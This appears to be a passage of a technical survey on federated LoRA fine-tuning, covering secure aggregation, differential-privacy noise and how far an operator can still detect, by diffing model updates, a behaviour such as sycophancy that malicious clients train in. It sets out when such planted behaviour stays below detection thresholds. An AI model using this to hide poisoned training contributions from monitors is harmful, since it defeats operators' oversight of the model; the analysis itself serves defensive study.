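*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) explains SecAgg, the first practical protocol for secure aggregation. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each entry of the update. One client adds the masks to its update and the other subtracts them from its own, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

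Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 80, and clients 2 and 3 share 45.

| Client | Value | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 30 + 80 = 115 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 30 + 45 = 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 − 80 − 45 = −116 | 84 |

The numbers sent add up to 121, which wraps round to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. Because the masks are random, client 1 was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing about client 1's value from the 15 alone. But a server that colludes with clients 2 and 3 can subtract their values from the sum to get client 1's.

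If a client disconnects partway through, its masks no longer cancel, and the remaining clients have to help the server reconstruct them. Mehmood and colleagues propose DisAgg, a protocol without masks. Each client splits its update into encrypted shares and sends them to a small committee of other clients. The committee members add up the shares they receive, and the server reconstructs only the total. The operator gets the same sum under either protocol.

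Masking works on whole numbers, so clients first round their updates to multiples of a small step. Mehmood and colleagues found that this rounding barely affects the model if the arithmetic wraps around at 2³² or more. For example, if 100 clients have entries between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −100 and 100, and 2³² values allow steps of about 0.00000005. Secure aggregation therefore leaves the aggregated update almost exact, and an operator can still diff it. However, the operator can no longer use methods that compare or score individual clients, such as Safe-FedLLM.

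### LoRA schemes that need only sums

FFA-LoRA fits secure aggregation well because the server only has to average B. *Fed-SB* (Singhal, Ponkshe and colleagues, 2025) goes further by placing a small r by r matrix R between B and A, so that the update is BRA. All clients share the same fixed B and A and train only R, so putting the average R between B and A gives the exact average of the client updates. At rank 200, an operator can find every change in R's 40,000 entries. However, the changes can only use input directions in the span of A and output directions in the span of B.

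FedASK, the method of Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, can recover the average product from sums even when clients train both factors. It takes two exchanges:

1. Every client multiplies its BA by the same thin random matrix and sends the result. From the sum of these results, the server finds a set of output directions that covers the combined update.
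2. The server sends those directions to the clients. Each client returns the part of its BA that uses them, and the sum of these parts gives the server the combined update.

Wen and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the random matrix has enough columns. The server then keeps the r strongest components as the new shared adapter, but an operator could save the full result for diffing. Their experiments did not include secure aggregation, although the algorithm uses only these sums from the clients.

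| Scheme | Sums the clients provide | What the server can compute |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | B and A | The factor average |
| FFA-LoRA | B | The exact average |
| RoLoRA and CFLoRA | The parts of B and A in training | The exact average |
| Fed-SB | R | The exact average |
| FedASK | Two compressed forms of BA | The exact average, with a wide enough random matrix |
| FedSA-LoRA | A | Only the A half of the update |

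The table omits FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA because both require the server to have each client's own B and A. Clients could instead multiply out BA and send the full matrix through secure aggregation, but for a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, they would send 128 times as many numbers as with B and A.

In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), as in FLoRA, the server and all the clients receive the individual adapters, so the clients' only protection is the noise they add beforehand. *DP-FedLoRA* nevertheless describes FLoRA's stacking as a secure way of combining updates that does not expose individual clients.

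### Sums over smaller groups

Secure aggregation also rules out many defences against malicious clients. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) points out that the server can still compute sums and means, but medians and trimmed means become unworkable because they require the server to compare individual values.

One compromise is to run secure aggregation in smaller groups. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, each client contributes a tenth of its group's mean instead of a hundredth of the overall mean. In the earlier example of the probe on an averaged update, this raises one harmful client's effect from about one to about three times the normal variation. The server can still average the ten group means to get the shared update. The drawbacks are that the server learns what each group of ten has in common, and that running ten tests per round instead of one produces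 more false alarms.

The server can identify a faulty client by comparing sums over overlapping groups of clients, an approach known as group testing. Suppose nine clients are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server sees the sum for each row and each column. If one client is faulty, one row and one column look suspicious, and the faulty client is where they cross. If two clients in different rows and columns are faulty, two rows and two columns look suspicious, which leaves four suspects. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) mentions FedGT, which uses group testing to find malicious clients under secure aggregation.

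Overlapping sums can also undo the privacy protection. If the server has the sums for clients 1 and 2, clients 1 and 3, and clients 2 and 3, it can add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get client 1's update exactly. The nine-client square is safer because its six sums do not determine nine updates. But a server that already had the four updates in a two-by-two square within it could calculate the other five.

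Assumpcao and Villas's system, FPP, spreads the test over many rounds instead. Clients report how well the shared model fits their own data. If the average loss rises by more than 25%, the server restores an earlier model and takes 15% off the reputation of every client that trained in the last round. A lower reputation makes a client less likely to be selected again. Honest clients regain reputation in good rounds, while a client that spoils every round it joins falls to 20% of its original reputation after ten rounds.

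With one client in twelve sending random noise, FPP reached about 80% accuracy on a small synthetic dataset, the same as without an attack. Sycophancy would be harder to detect this way, because if many clients train on their users' approval, a more sycophantic model may fit their data better and so lower the reported loss.

### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation places no limit on what the sum itself reveals, but differential privacy does. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and any set U of possible outputs,

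P(output from D is in U) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in U) + δ

A small ε means one unit of data can barely change the probability of any result. The constant δ, often 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions. Under user-level privacy, the unit is everything one client contributes.

Clipping and noise provide this guarantee. Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit C to length C without changing its direction. For example, with C = 1, the update (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). A client therefore cannot dominate the average by returning a very large update. However, if clients clip their own updates, a dishonest client could skip this step, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from noticing.

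The noise consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled to C. How much of it reaches the aggregated update depends on who adds it:

- If each of N clients adds noise of standard deviation s to its own update, the mean has noise of s/√N. Each client has protection even against the server.
- If the server adds noise of s once, to the sum, the mean has noise of only s/N. But the server has already seen the exact sum, so this protects clients only from people who see the finished model.
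- With secure aggregation, each client can add a smaller amount, s/√N, so that the noise in the sum is s in total. The mean again has noise of s/N, and the server never sees the sum without it.

With 100 clients, the noise in the mean is 0.1s in the first arrangement and 0.01s in the other two. In the second arrangement, an operator could diff the exact sum before adding the noise. However, acting on the result, for instance by cancelling a release, could reveal information that the privacy guarantee does not cover.

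### Noise multiplied by noise

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, show why LoRA handles noise badly. If a client adds the random matrices N_B and N_A to its factors, the product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_B A + N_B N_A

The two middle terms, B N_A and N_B A, are linear in the noise, so doubling the noise doubles them. B N_A produces outputs the adapter learned, but in response to random inputs, while N_B A responds to the right inputs with random outputs. The last term, N_B N_A, is random on both sides and quadratic in the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples it.

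For square matrices with the same amount of noise in both factors, the quadratic term exceeds the linear ones when the squared norm of the noise in one factor is larger than the squared norms of B and A combined. In a simulated example with a 1024 by 1024 matrix, Liu and colleagues found that low noise disturbed a LoRA update less than a full-matrix update. At high noise, the quadratic term dominated and the LoRA update was disturbed more.

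The damage to accuracy can be large. Singhal and colleagues trained BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with three clients and three possible answers:

| Scheme | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 49.6% | 61.0% |
| FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| FFA-LoRA | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Fed-SB, rank 64 | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Quadratic noise cannot be the only reason for FedIT's low scores, because FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA clients also train both factors. Singhal and colleagues suspect that noise makes the clients' updates differ more, which would also increase FedIT's aggregation error.

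FFA-LoRA and Fed-SB avoid the quadratic term because each has only one trainable matrix to add noise to. Fed-SB at rank 64 also has about a twelfth as many trainable parameters as FedIT in this experiment, so the same noise per parameter adds up to less total noise.

Freezing A did not always help. In the FedASK experiments, Llama 2 13B trained with ordinary factor averaging solved 48.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems without differential privacy and 15.5% at ε = 1. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 14.2% with FFA-LoRA, which freezes A, and from 50.0% to 22.7% with FedASK.

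When privacy is on, FedASK clients train only B, and the server then splits the combined update into a new B and a new A. If all clients hold the same A, the combined update is the sum of their B matrices multiplied by that A, so the new A cannot contain input directions outside the old A's span. Wen and colleagues present the split as a way to update both factors, but an operator who diffs a private FedASK model will find input directions only within the span of the initial A, as with FFA-LoRA.

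In Liu and colleagues' LA-LoRA method, clients train B on odd steps and A on even steps. Liu and colleagues say this eliminates the quadratic term, but it does so only for a single step. After several steps, both factors contain noise, and their product includes N_B N_A again. Alternating still worked much better than training both factors at once. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, it raised an image classifier's accuracy from 30.6% to 53.1% at ε = 3.

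LA-LoRA also smooths each noisy gradient by averaging neighbouring entries, with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 divided by 16. This cuts independent noise to about half its size and brought the classifier to 62.0%. On the language tasks, smoothing added less than one percentage point. Neighbouring entries in a language model's matrices may be largely unrelated, in which case smoothing weakens the signal as much as the noise. Smoothing also makes the remaining noise correlated, and an operator has to allow for this when judging whether a singular direction is real.

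In *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) let each layer switch independently between training A and training B from round to round. They report gains of up to 7.5 points over other federated LoRA methods on a set of language tasks. An operator who diffs two rounds of such a model should record which matrix each layer trained, because the diff would show new input directions in some layers and new outputs in others.

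All these experiments measured accuracy. None tested whether an operator could still read a behaviour from the noisy update.

### When noise hides a direction

For noise added to a full matrix, random-matrix theory gives a fairly exact answer. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, and give every entry independent noise of standard deviation s. The largest singular value of the noise alone is about

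s(√m + √n)

Now add a single piece of strength θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, show that if the piece is strong enough to stand out, it produces a singular value of about

√((θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)) / θ

The piece starts to stand out where these two expressions are equal. Squaring both and collecting terms gives (θ² − s²√(mn))² = 0, so the threshold is

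θ = s × (mn)^¼

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the threshold is 64s. Below it, the largest singular value looks the same as it would without the piece, and the top singular directions are almost unrelated to the piece's own. At 128s, twice the threshold, the cosine similarity between them is 0.87. If one client in 100 contributes a piece of strength 1, exact averaging shrinks it to 0.01, so the noise in the mean would have to be below 0.00016 for the piece to exceed the threshold.

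An operator who has a reference direction can detect a much weaker piece. Measuring the noisy matrix along one fixed pair of input and output directions gives θ plus noise with standard deviation s, so a piece of strength 3s is three standard deviations above zero. Searching for an unknown direction requires a piece about 20 times as strong, because noise produces large values somewhere among so many possible directions. This favours contrastive weight steering over singular value decomposition in a private system, provided the reference is good. If the cosine similarity between the reference and the real change were 0.1, the change would need a strength of 30s to reach the same three standard deviations.

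Running more probe inputs does not remove the noise added for differential privacy, because the noise in the weights is the same for every text. It can therefore produce a constant bias, and an operator using the Activation Difference Lens may decode a random vector into words.

### Noise on the factors

The threshold of 64s does not apply to noise on B and A, because their product still has rank at most r. Noise on a full 4096 by 4096 matrix spreads over 4,096 pieces, and the strongest has about 1/32 of the noise's total size. Noise on the factors of a rank-16 adapter spreads over only 16 pieces. If it spreads evenly, each has a quarter of the total size, which is eight times the share of the strongest piece in the full matrix. The result can look like an ordinary adapter with 16 strong pieces, which could mislead a classifier that relies on energy concentration or spectral entropy.

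The simplest case is FFA-LoRA, where only B contains noise. If the rows of A are orthonormal, the update has the same singular values as the noisy 4096 by 16 matrix B. The threshold falls to about s × (4096 × 16)^¼ = 16s, though this is only approximate with 16 columns because the theory assumes large matrices. A piece can stand out from the noise and still be hard to read. At 32s, the formulas give the estimated output direction a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the true one, and it takes about 64s to reach 0.7. The noise therefore obscures the output directions, which are the most informative part of an FFA-LoRA update.

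The noise formula in *DP-FedLoRA* gives an idea of how many clients this requires. Each client clips its finished B to length C and adds noise of

s = C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 4.8C. (Two clipped matrices can differ by 2C, so the noise should strictly be twice as large.) The threshold of 16s is then about 78C, but a single client's piece cannot be stronger than C. If every client's update contains the same piece at strength C, averaging preserves that strength and reduces the noise to s/√N, so the piece reaches the threshold with about 6,000 clients. If secure aggregation lets the clients split the noise between them, the noise in the mean falls to s/N, and about 78 clients are enough. Secure aggregation can therefore make a common behaviour much easier for the server to see, because each client no longer has to add enough noise to hide its own update.

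These figures are for one matrix in one round. Protecting many matrices over many rounds requires more noise for the same overall ε.

### A limit on every method

Better diffing methods can get more out of a noisy update, but user-level privacy sets a limit that none of them can exceed. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a particular client took part. Any test, whether it uses singular directions, a crosscoder or a trained reader, raises an alarm for some set U of possible updates. Let D be the data with the client included and D′ the data without it. The definition of differential privacy then becomes

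true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a test with a 5% false positive rate can detect the client with probability at most 2.718 × 0.05 + δ ≈ 0.136 + δ. If the stated ε covers the whole training run, the limit also applies to an operator who combines the updates from every round.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate with 5% false positives | Highest true-positive rate with 1% false positives |
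|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 7.4% |
| 4 | No limit | 54.6% |
| 8 | No limit | No limit |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and multiplying it by 5% gives 149, far above the highest possible rate of 1. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so it rules out almost nothing. Both figures omit δ, which must be added to each. The noise may still make the client hard to detect at ε = 8, but the guarantee no longer ensures that it does.

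The limit also weakens when several clients teach the same behaviour. Removing k clients one at a time means applying the inequality k times, which replaces e^ε with e^(kε) and increases the δ term. At ε = 1 and 5% false positives, the limit rises from 13.6% with one client to 36.9% with two, and with three there is no limit. User-level privacy can therefore hide one sycophantic client while still letting an operator detect sycophancy that many clients share.

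The inequality also limits how much a client can affect the model. Let U be the set of models that flatter their users. If the shared model would be in U with probability 1% without a certain client, then at ε = 1 the probability with that client is at most 2.7% plus δ. A single client that the server cannot detect is therefore also unlikely to change the model's behaviour, as long as the client clips its update.

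### Protecting a client or a single example

Most published results for private LoRA do not offer this user-level guarantee. Liu et al., Wen et al. and Kim et al. define privacy for a single training example, and Singhal et al. clip the gradient of each example separately. At ε = 1, a server with a 5% false positive rate could detect that a particular conversation was in the training data at most 13.6% of the time. This per-example guarantee gives almost no protection to a behaviour that a client taught with 500 conversations. To get an ε of 1 for the whole client by applying the inequality 500 times, each example would need an ε of 0.002.

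The differential privacy guarantee is also weaker against the server than against outsiders. Liu and colleagues calculate ε for outsiders, who see only the finished model. The server receives each client's noisy update separately, so for the server they multiply ε by √(N/q), where N is the number of clients and q is the share that takes part in each round. Their language experiments had 20 clients and a q of 0.2, which makes the factor 10. An ε of 1 for outsiders is therefore an ε of 10 for the server, which puts no practical limit on what the server can learn about even a single example.
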